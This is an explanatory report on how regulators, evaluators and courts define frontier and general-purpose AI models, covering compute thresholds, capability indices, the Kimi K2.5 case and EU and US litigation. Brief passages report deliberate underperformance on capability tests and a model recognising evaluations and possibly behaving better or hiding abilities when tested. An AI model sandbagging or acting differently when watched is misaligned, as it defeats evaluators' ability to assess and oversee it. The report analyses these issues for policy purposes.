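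A general-purpose model with mediocre overall scores but exceptional hacking ability could qualify under the Forum's definition, which accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities, but not under the auditing definition. Unlike the auditing definition, the Forum's compares models only with widely deployed ones, so an unreleased model cannot raise the Forum's standard.

Brundage and colleagues chose capabilities over compute because capabilities relate more directly to risk. They concede that compute and revenue are easier to administer, and that if progress slowed sharply, a one-year window would cover very few systems. Their definition misses specialised systems that are dangerous in one field but score poorly overall. They suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could catch these.

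Government evaluators use looser definitions. The International AI Safety Report treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The British government's working definition at the Bletchley summit, where it launched what is now the UK AI Security Institute, covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Neither the institute nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appears to have published a numerical test for choosing models. CAISI also evaluates models below the statutory thresholds. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including the May 2025 version of R1, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the European threshold for systemic risk and 4% of California's.

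According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators choose which systems to test by considering how risky each is likely to be and how much they would learn from testing it. They have to choose because probably only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. Which models they can examine closely also depends partly on whether developers cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic have standing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release.

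### Placing a model from outside

Outsiders can estimate training compute well when a developer publishes a model's design. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has disclosed that its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token and that it trained the model on about 30 trillion tokens in two stages. The European Commission's short formula then gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI gives the same figure and labels it "likely".

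Estimates for closed models are much less certain. Epoch AI labels its figure of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 "speculative", and if the true number were just over one and a half times as large, the model would exceed California's threshold. Epoch's May 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outsiders can therefore apply the statutory test most reliably to open models, many of which are too small to meet it.

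For closed models, performance is easier to observe. Epoch AI says the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, and it makes the index's code public. A single benchmark would not work for long because most become too easy within one to three years. Google DeepMind funded the paper that describes the method, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

The index assumes that each benchmark has a difficulty (D) and a slope (a), and that each model has a capability (C). Together these determine the score to expect:

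expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the difficulties of benchmarks and the capabilities of models together, so two models need not have taken the same test, as long as other models connect their results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* likens the method to those examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 98%.

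The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and recalculates every score as new results arrive. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4. By November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169.

These scores are less exact than they look. The range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.8 to 167.5, and uncertainty grows when a model nears the top of the available tests. In a simplified model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, one benchmark result estimates the capability of a hypothetical GPT-6 to within 0.75 points, but the margin widens to 4 points if GPT-6 scores 95%. In the example above, a ten-point gain in capability raises the benchmark score by 38 percentage points in the middle of the curve and by only 10 near the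 top.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposals

The European Commission has looked at how a regulator could classify models by capability. In October 2025, its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), released six studies by outside experts, including the one by Erben and colleagues on compute. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to measure the generality that the AI Act requires of a general-purpose model. They start from 14 cognitive abilities and keep four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Their test uses a bank of more than 16,000 questions, which a language model rated for how much of each ability they demand. A model's level in an ability is the level of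 demand at which it succeeds half the time.

Ideally each level would correspond to a share of the human population, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Confirming a level 5 question directly would take about 100,000 participants, so the researchers would extrapolate from easier questions.

Burden and colleagues do not prescribe a threshold, and their results show how hard it would be to pick one. They suggest that 4.0 roughly matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table and Llama 3.1 405B averages 3.73, so neither would qualify. A distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters would, at 4.13. Excluding Llama would conflict with the AI Act, which presumes that this model has systemic risk, a tier that only general-purpose models can be in. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would include both GPT-4o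 and Llama, but also a distilled model half the size of the 14-billion-parameter one. The Commission's test of 10^23 operations is cruder, but it does not exclude GPT-4o.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, address the upper tier. They combine benchmark scores using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum that best captures how models differ. For 33 models and four tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, this gives:

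score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

K is the model's score on MMLU-Pro (knowledge), S on GPQA-diamond (science), M on MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and P on HumanEval (programming). Each score is between 0 and 1.

A regulator would then choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. The study uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example reference. Llama 3.1 405B scores about 0.5 and falls short, while DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83 and qualifies. A compute test would reverse both results, because Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and DeepSeek-V3's published design implies only about 3.3 × 10^24.

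For most models, the choice of reference model determines whether they count as frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Even the preview version of o1, which scores 2.79, would exclude DeepSeek-V3 as well if used as the reference. The researchers leave the choice to the regulator and recommend updating the reference model and the tests every six months.

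To save money, they would test in stages, and a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Developers might make a model look weak on purpose, by training it to fail or by testing it badly. The proposed safeguards include detailed test instructions, reports from whistleblowers, and a rule that the regulator's result prevails if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the same methods. They also expect reputational damage to discourage cheating, since customers see the same scores.

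The study also shows that such scores can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, scored −2.66, below the much older Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The researchers knew the model well enough to recognise this as a fault in the test, but it would be easier to miss with an unfamiliar model.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" system that would classify models by both their general capabilities and their tendency to cause harm. All models would take inexpensive capability tests and a screen for manipulation and loss of control. Models that crossed a capability threshold, raised concerns in the screen or were meant for high-risk uses would then take more demanding tests on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks.

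These tests were not ready in 2025. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity benchmarks as fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control as early work. One manipulation test measures whether an AI can persuade another AI to transfer money, which may reveal little about how well it can manipulate people. The staged design also weakens the proposal's main advantage. A model with modest general scores but unusual skill in biology might never reach the biology tests, unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use. It would also be hard to classify legally, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

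### One model under different definitions

Kimi K2.5 shows how much the definitions differ. Moonshot released the model on 27 January 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Definition | Test | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Above 10^23 operations and generates language | Yes | Yes |
| EU: systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations; otherwise matches the most advanced models | Probably not | Probably not |
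| California: frontier model | Above 10^26 operations | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Outperforms all other models widely deployed for 12 months | Yes | No |
| Brundage and colleagues | No more than a year behind the state of the art | Yes | No |

The model falls most clearly outside California's definition, since it used about 6% of the compute required. The estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations is 58% of the EU threshold for presumed systemic risk. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, both of which the Commission counts. These would have to add more than 70% to the total to reach the threshold, which seems unlikely, but only Moonshot can rule it out.

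Kimi K2.5 could also qualify for the EU's upper tier through its capabilities. When Moonshot released it, it was more than five points behind the leaders, GPT-5.2 at 153.7 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and a regulator could have cited that to argue that Kimi K2.5 matched the leaders. The regulator would have a stronger case if it compared Kimi K2.5 with the older reference models that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested. Claude Opus 4, which is larger than Claude Sonnet 4, scores 143.4.

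Kimi K2.5 easily met the Forum's definition at release. The relevant comparison was with models in wide use since January 2025. The leading models released within a few weeks of that date, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score about 142. Kimi K2.5 also met the auditing definition, because the state of the art had passed Kimi K2.5's level less than six months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5. But Brundage and colleagues designed their audits mainly for closed models, so an auditor following their proposal might accept that Kimi K2.5 was frontier AI and still not audit it.

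On these scores, the model stopped being frontier under both definitions on 7 August 2026, when GPT-5 had been available for a year. That date is uncertain because GPT-5 leads the model by only 1.8 points. By late November, Gemini 3 Pro, which has a larger lead, had also been available for a year.

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is almost the reverse case. Epoch AI speculatively estimates its training compute at 5.0 × 10^26 operations, 86 times that of Kimi K2.5, and gives it a slightly lower score, 147.4. If the estimate is roughly right, Grok 4 meets California's definition permanently, even though evaluators using a one-year window no longer need to consider it.

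### Test results as grounds for designation

The Commission may consider benchmarks when it designates a model below the compute threshold. The main danger in relying on a high score is contamination, where test questions or close copies end up in the model's training data. *How far behind are open models* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trail closed ones by about four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

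A ten-month lag falls within a one-year window, so contamination would rarely change whether evaluators count the best open models as frontier. Contamination matters more under the AI Act, where the question is whether a model matches the most advanced ones. A designation that relied only on public benchmarks would be easy to challenge. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep some test questions hidden.

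Practical demonstrations may be more persuasive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tests, so such a demonstration could show that it was dangerous but not that it matched them.

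Low scores are weaker evidence of a model's capability than high ones, because a model may fail when the evaluator sets up the test badly, as happened with DeepSeek-R1, or when its safeguards intervene. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on about 8% of tasks in one widely used index. Evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the product that customers received. Measuring the model alone suits the AI Act better, because the Act classifies models and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt one. But outsiders may not be able to do this, and they could not test the unreleased Claude Mythos 5 at all.

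Some models can also tell when they are in a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told evaluators that it thought they were testing it. Such a model might hide an ability, though it could not display one it lacked. It might also behave better in a test than in use, which would undermine Vanschoren's second trigger in particular.

Evaluations are better suited to placing models in the upper tier than to exempting them from it, because a high score on fresh questions is good evidence that a model has an ability, while a poor score may have several causes, accidental or deliberate. The Commission should be most cautious about benchmark forecasts from providers that want an exemption.

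The AI Office is trying to develop its own tests. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on evaluating risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. According to Brundage and colleagues, it also took part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents with Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other countries. The Office has since organised a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The name suggests testing inside a provider's systems, which the Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations allows. This would help the Office test safeguards and unreleased models, but it would still have to replace its tests regularly.

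## How European courts test thresholds and designations

No court in the European Union appears to have ruled on what counts as a general-purpose AI model, or on whether a particular model has systemic risk. The Commission has not publicly designated any model, so companies have had little to challenge. But EU judges have ruled several times on two older laws with a similar design. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a company above certain size thresholds is a "gatekeeper" with special duties towards rivals and customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those rulings concerned users and money, so any conclusion drawn from them about training compute is an inference.

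### Who can sue, and where

A company that disagrees with a Commission decision can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul it. If the company loses, it can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months and ten days, but only on points of law, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper* (2026) notes.

An AI provider could sue over a designation, or over a decision rejecting its arguments against the compute presumption. It could probably also sue over a refusal to reassess a designation if the Commission had examined its new reasons, because EU courts do not let a company reopen an old decision by asking again and suing over the same answer. A provider that notifies the Commission of a large model and raises no objection may never receive a decision, and would then have nothing to challenge in court. Judges can normally only annul a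 designation or leave it in place, but under Article 101 of the AI Act they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A member state can challenge any Commission decision, so France could contest one about a Mistral model. Private parties that did not receive the decision find it harder to sue, because they generally have to show that it affects them directly and individually. A campaign group that thought the Commission had wrongly exempted a model would struggle to show this. Even a direct competitor can fail, as the browser company Opera did when it went to court to have Microsoft's Edge treated as a gatekeeper (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). Outsiders can sometimes join someone else's case. eucrim's *Case T-348/23* lists a research body, the European Information Society Institute, among those who supported the Commission against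 the fashion retailer Zalando.

A dispute could also start in a national court, for instance if a business customer sued a developer for documentation that only providers of general-purpose models must supply. The national judge can ask the Court of Justice what the Act means. The Court's answer binds other national courts that face the same problem, according to its press release on a copyright case, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

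In all these cases, the judges would interpret the Act themselves and would not be bound by the Guidelines, because the EU treaties give the Court of Justice final authority to interpret EU law.

The Guidelines do constrain the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 cartel case, the Court of Justice held that an authority that publishes rules of practice cannot depart from them in a particular case without good reasons. A provider could therefore hold the Commission to the parts of the Guidelines that help it, such as the exclusion of failed experiments from the compute total, while asking the judges to ignore the unfavourable parts.

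### ByteDance and the burden of disproving a number

The DMA's presumption works much like the AI Act's. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue or a market value of €75 billion, and if one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the only gatekeeper that did not meet the revenue test, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*. The Commission designated it in September 2023 because of its market value.

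ByteDance replied that its market value came mostly from China and that its EU revenue was low. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*, it also argued that it had no ecosystem of connected services through which to extend its power, and that many TikTok users were also on other social networks. The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the argument about China failed because the judges accepted that a high global market value, together with many European users, was a sign of ByteDance's financial strength, even if it earned little from those users at the time.

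The DMA requires a company to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The General Court took this to mean that the arguments must succeed with "a high degree of plausibility". ByteDance appealed, arguing that raising doubts should be enough. At a hearing before 15 judges in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also used other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok (Foo (2026), in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

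The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet, but on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, an independent adviser to the court, recommended dismissing the parts of the appeal that the court had asked about. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) gives a critical account of the opinion. Biondi would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If they meet this standard, Biondi thinks the Commission must open a market investigation rather than simply reject them.

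The AI Act's wording is close to the DMA's. A provider must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to demonstrate that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risk. The Commission's Guidelines add the DMA's word "manifestly". A court might require more of an AI provider than it did of ByteDance, because a successful argument under the DMA leads only to an investigation, while one under the AI Act ends the provider's extra duties.

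Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations and argues that 60% of them went into video, leaving only 6 × 10^24 for language. This argument resembles ByteDance's point about China. It breaks down the total but does not show that the model is less capable than the best ones. The developer would probably also need strong test evidence of that.

AI developers may have a stronger argument about the timing of the evidence. Biondi considers that a company must submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel objects that in competition law the authority carries the burden of proof and companies can produce new evidence in court. The restriction was tolerable for ByteDance, because a company knows its market value and number of users when it notifies the Commission. An AI developer may have to notify before training starts, when the best evidence about its model does not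 yet exist. If the Commission rejected the developer's forecasts and the finished model turned out to be mediocre, a court would have a good reason not to follow the DMA cases too closely.

### Zalando, Amazon and a fixed user count

A platform above the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, a tenth of the EU's population, cannot avoid designation by arguing that it is harmless, because the threshold is not a presumption. Zalando disputed how its users were counted. It sells its own stock and lets other businesses sell through a "Partner Programme", and only the programme makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all the site's users, more than 83 million. Zalando wanted to count users in proportion to the partners' share of sales, which gave about 30 million.

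The General Court agreed that selling Zalando's own stock did not count, but dismissed the case in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025)). Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports that the Commission could treat all users as having seen the partners' offers because Zalando could not tell which of them had.

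The same reasoning could hurt an AI developer with poor records. Suppose its data centre logs show 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer says that 4 × 10^24 were failed experiments. If it can prove this, the total falls to 9 × 10^24 and the presumption does not apply. If it never logged the experiments separately, a court might let the Commission count them too.

Zalando also argued that the DSA was too vague to be valid. According to Courthouse News, the judges answered that some uncertainty is unavoidable because "active recipient" has to work for many kinds of platform. They also found a simple user threshold reasonable given the risks that very large platforms can create. A provider that challenged "significant generality" as too vague would probably get a similar answer. That answer would not settle what the phrase means, so the provider could still argue that its own model was too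 narrow to meet it.

Zalando said it would appeal. It complained to Euronews (2025) that without a common way of counting users, the Commission applied the law unevenly.

Amazon challenged the threshold itself. It had reported more than 45 million users, according to Pingen (2025), in *GC*, and asked the General Court to find the provision containing that figure unlawful. Under EU law, a company that challenges a decision can argue that the rule behind it is invalid, even if it is too late to challenge the rule directly. The judges let the case proceed despite objections from the Council, the Commission and a consumer organisation (Global Freedom of Expression, 2026).

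Amazon relied on fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, and argued that online shops do not pose systemic risks. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It held that lawmakers had made no manifest error in deciding that platforms of this size, including marketplaces, could spread illegal content or harm consumers. SpaceDaily reported that Amazon intended to appeal.

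A challenge to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would face the same deferential test. The threshold is easier to defend than the DSA's in one respect, because an AI provider can argue that its model is an exception, so a mistake in the threshold does less damage. But it is harder to justify as a measure of risk. A platform's number of users directly measures how many people a harm could reach, while training compute indicates danger only through its loose connection with capability. The developer would still have to show that lawmakers were plainly wrong to use compute, not just that another measure was better.

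### What the Commission may count as one thing

Apple challenged the Commission for treating the versions of its App Store for different devices as one service. In July 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's approach, because the versions share the purpose of connecting app developers with users. AI providers could bring a similar challenge to the Commission's practice of treating models from the same large pre-training run as a single model, though Apple's defeat suggests that judges will accept some grouping. But the court relied on shared purpose, and the Commission groups models by shared pre-training. A provider could therefore argue that a coding assistant and a chatbot are separate models because they have different purposes, even if they came from the same pre-training run.

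The judges also refused to hear Apple's complaints about its iMessage messaging service, which the Commission had decided not to designate. Courts may likewise refuse to hear an AI company's objection to something the Commission wrote about its model if the company avoided classification.

In June 2026 the General Court partly sided with Meta against the Commission in another DMA dispute, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

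A provider may win its case too late to benefit. Zalando waited more than two years from its designation to a judgment, and Apple almost three. ByteDance got a ruling less than eleven months after its designation because the court agreed to an expedited procedure (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024)), but its appeal has lasted more than two years. Suing does not suspend a company's duties, and the president of the General Court refused ByteDance's request to suspend them. At that pace, a leading model could become obsolete before a court decided whether it had been correctly classified.

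### A counting method in the wrong legal form

The most successful challenges were about procedure. The Commission charges very large platforms an annual supervision fee, and each platform's share depends on its number of users. For 2023, the Commission estimated user numbers with a common method based on data from outside firms, and it attached the method to the decision it sent to each company. Meta and TikTok both sued the Commission.

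In September 2025 the General Court annulled both fee decisions. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the method was "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states can veto delegated acts but not individual fee decisions. According to eucrim's summary of the ruling, the Commission had upset the balance between the EU's institutions by avoiding the delegated-act procedure.

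The victory was narrow. The court found no error affecting the companies' duty to pay, and it kept the decisions in force for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct their form. It also accepted that the Commission may adopt a common method, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It did not decide whether data from outside firms were a fair basis for the count (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*).

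A comparable argument could be made about the AI Act. The Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, but most of the counting rules are in the annex of the Guidelines, which neither the Parliament nor the member states could block. Article 53(5) of the Act allows the Commission to make binding rules, through delegated acts, on how to measure and calculate the quantities in a provider's technical documentation, which include training compute.

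Suppose a model's training took 9 × 10^24 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25 if its developer includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Under the Guidelines that compute counts, and the Commission decides that the model has systemic risk. The developer could argue that the rule on synthetic data is essential because it decides the case, and that it therefore belonged in a delegated act. The Commission would answer that its annex is not binding, that providers may use other methods, and that it has only interpreted the word "cumulative" in the Act.

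The Commission would probably win that dispute, because a recital of the Act expressly includes synthetic data generation. It would have more trouble defending rules that have no such support in the text, such as the rule that a merged model inherits the compute behind all its parts, or the rule that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

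The Zalando and Meta cases are broadly consistent. The Commission designated Zalando without a common counting method, and the judges upheld the designation on the facts. It lost to Meta and TikTok when it used a common method that it had not adopted properly. A court would therefore probably not strike down the annex on compute, since there is no binding rule to annul, but it would ask whether the Act itself supports the compute total in the case before it. A decision based only on the Guidelines would be vulnerable. A fine imposed on the same basis would be more vulnerable still, because companies must be able to foresee from the law what an authority can punish.

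The lower threshold of 10^23 operations is even easier for a court to set aside, because it appears only in the Guidelines. If the Commission fined a small developer, it would have to persuade the judges that the developer's model was general enough to meet the Act's definition. Exceeding the threshold would only be evidence of that.

Even a successful procedural challenge might change little, because judges could keep a classification in force while the Commission put the same rule into a delegated act, much as they did with the fees.

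### AI definitions in copyright cases

European courts have so far dealt with advanced AI mainly in copyright disputes, and the AI Act's definitions have had little visible effect on the results. In *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, a Hungarian publisher accuses Google of using its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and of reproducing them in answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) lists two copyright directives and Hungarian law as the legal framework, but not the AI Act. The alleged copying took place between June 2023 and May 2024, before the Act was in force.

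In November 2026 Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. If the court did answer, Szpunar would generally allow training under an existing exception for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns). The chatbot's answers are riskier for Google because they may infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot got around a paywall, or if an answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. His analysis does not depend on how general the model is. The court has not yet ruled.

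German courts have been stricter with developers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, because OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and ChatGPT could reproduce them. The central question was whether memorising lyrics counts as copying, so a small, specialised model that had memorised the same songs would presumably have infringed too. The law firm Herzog reports that the case is on appeal and that a German court later ruled against the music generator Suno. The Guidelines suggest that a model which only makes music is too narrow to be general-purpose, but falling outside that definition would not have protected Suno from the copyright claim. Herzog reads the ruling as confirming that neither training abroad nor compliance with regulation protects a developer from such claims.

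The AI Act's definition could matter more in a dispute about opt-outs. Publishers can exclude their work from text and data mining, and the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those exclusions. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines this duty. A developer that copies excluded articles may infringe copyright whatever kind of model it is building, but it needs the policy only if its model is general-purpose. A publisher might sue a developer for having no policy, and the developer might reply that its model is too narrow to need one. It is uncertain whether national law would let a publisher rely on the duty, since the Commission enforces it. If national law allowed this, the judge could ask the Court of Justice what "significant generality" means before the Commission had designated any model.

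## How American courts handle definitions of advanced AI

No American court appears to have decided whether a particular model is a "frontier model" or a "foundation model", or how a developer must count its training compute. xAI has sued over three state AI laws, but no judge in those cases has yet had to interpret a definition of advanced AI. Anyone describing how courts would read California's SB 53 must therefore infer it from how they read other statutes.

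### Reading the statute

A judge starts with the statute's own definition. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court applied a statutory definition of "whistleblower" even though people ordinarily use the word more broadly. By the same rule, a company whose model leads every public benchmark is not a frontier developer in California if it trained the model with 8 × 10^25 operations. This would be true even if engineers and journalists called it a frontier model and the company advertised it as one.

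Ordinary meaning matters more when a definition contains words the legislature left undefined, such as "broad" and "generality". Judges consult dictionaries and the surrounding text, and for technical words they look at how specialists use the term. Engineers have no agreed test for whether a data set is broad, though they agree on what a floating-point operation is.

Courts occasionally read a statutory definition more narrowly because of the ordinary meaning of the term it defines. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox. The statutory definition covered almost any toxic chemical, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it to her, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. The developer of a very large protein model could similarly argue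 that nobody would call its model a foundation for a wide range of products.

If the text is still unclear, California courts look at a bill's history, including committee analyses. This could help where the definition leaves a gap, as when one company trains a model to just under 10^26 operations and another finishes it. A judge who read the analyses might well conclude that legislators had not meant to exempt both companies. But such documents contain mistakes. The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 describes the compute threshold as a speed rather than a total number of operations, and a judge would have to ignore that description.

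Experts can testify about facts, such as how many operations a training log records, but they cannot tell the court what the law means. In federal court, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. If the experts' estimates conflict, the judge or jury has to choose between them. In an ordinary civil case, the state has to prove only that its version is more likely than not to be true. If the best estimate of a model's training compute were 1.1 × 10^26 operations, give or take 30%, the true figure might be below California's threshold, but the state would still have the stronger case.

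### No automatic deference

For forty years, federal courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency's reading can still persuade them, especially if it draws on technical expertise. If Congress enacted a definition of "frontier model" and the Commerce Department published guidelines on counting compute, a court could find the guidelines helpful and still reject them.

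*Loper Bright* allows a legislature to give an agency the power to define a term. The defence bill that defines a frontier model as one the Secretary of Defense designates would do roughly this. A court would then ask whether the Secretary had stayed within the limits Congress set, and would give much less scrutiny to whether the model was at the frontier.

*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it does not apply to state laws. California's courts give an agency's interpretation as much weight as the circumstances justify, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to adjust its definitions. New York's courts are more willing to defer when a question calls for an agency's expertise, though they decide purely legal questions themselves. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the amended RAISE Act, so its view of how to count synthetic data might carry some weight.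 A federal judge hearing a case about either law would have to predict how the state's highest court would read it.

### Why a number is harder to attack

A law that is too vague violates the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Under a Supreme Court test quoted in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a law is too vague if it fails to give "a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice" of what it prohibits, or is so "standardless" that it invites discriminatory enforcement.

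A developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations, and an official who dislikes a company cannot move the threshold to catch it. Definitions based on risk are more open to challenges for vagueness. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk was enough. A law that defined frontier models only as those posing a serious risk might similarly leave a company guessing whether its model was covered.

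The phrase "designed for generality of output" in California's definition of a foundation model falls somewhere between the two. It does not specify how many kinds of output a model needs, or whose intention counts if the developer planned a coding tool and customers use it to write poetry. But the Supreme Court upheld a comparable phrase in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a town that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court held that a businessperson would understand "designed" to refer to the manufacturer's design. It also allowed more vagueness in laws that regulate business and carry civil penalties than in criminal laws.

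The compute threshold also makes the vaguer words around it harder to challenge. "Generality" matters only for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and almost every company that can afford to train one is building a model that is obviously general. Courts usually reject a vagueness claim from someone whom the law clearly covers, so such a company would struggle to argue that the term is unclear at the margins. The developer of a protein model above the threshold would have a better case, because it is less clear whether such a model counts as general.

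A claim that the 10^26 threshold is arbitrary would probably also fail, even though a clear threshold is not necessarily a sensible one. When no fundamental right is involved, courts uphold an economic classification if they can imagine a rational reason for it. This test is even more lenient than the one European judges applied to Amazon's challenge. Frontier laws are harder for the states to defend because they require companies to publish information, and a company can argue that this involves its right to free speech.

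### xAI and the training-data law

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law covers systems available to Californians, including free ones, and reaches back to models released in 2022. It has no threshold for compute or company size, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out, so a small developer has the same duty as xAI.

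xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, argued that the law was unconstitutional because the summary would destroy its trade secrets without compensation, the state was forcing it to speak, and the law was too vague. In the introduction to its motion, xAI complained that AB 2013 gives no guidance about which AI systems it covers. In the detailed argument, it dropped this point and attacked the duty instead, objecting that the law does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that a "high-level summary" might mean 100 words or 100 pages.

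Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he was unimpressed by xAI's objection to the word "dataset", since xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint and explained it in its motion as a collection of information from various sources. Bernal did not make a final ruling on the vagueness claim, but found too little evidence to conclude that xAI was likely to win it.

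One part of the ruling could help California defend SB 53. xAI had argued that AB 2013's list of required topics was open-ended because the summary must include them but is "not limited to" them. Bernal relied on earlier decisions that a list of criteria need not be complete to give fair warning. SB 53's rule on counting compute also lists what the total "shall include" without listing any exclusions. The comparison is imperfect because an extra topic in a summary gives a developer some extra work, while an extra category of compute could decide whether the law covers the developer at all.

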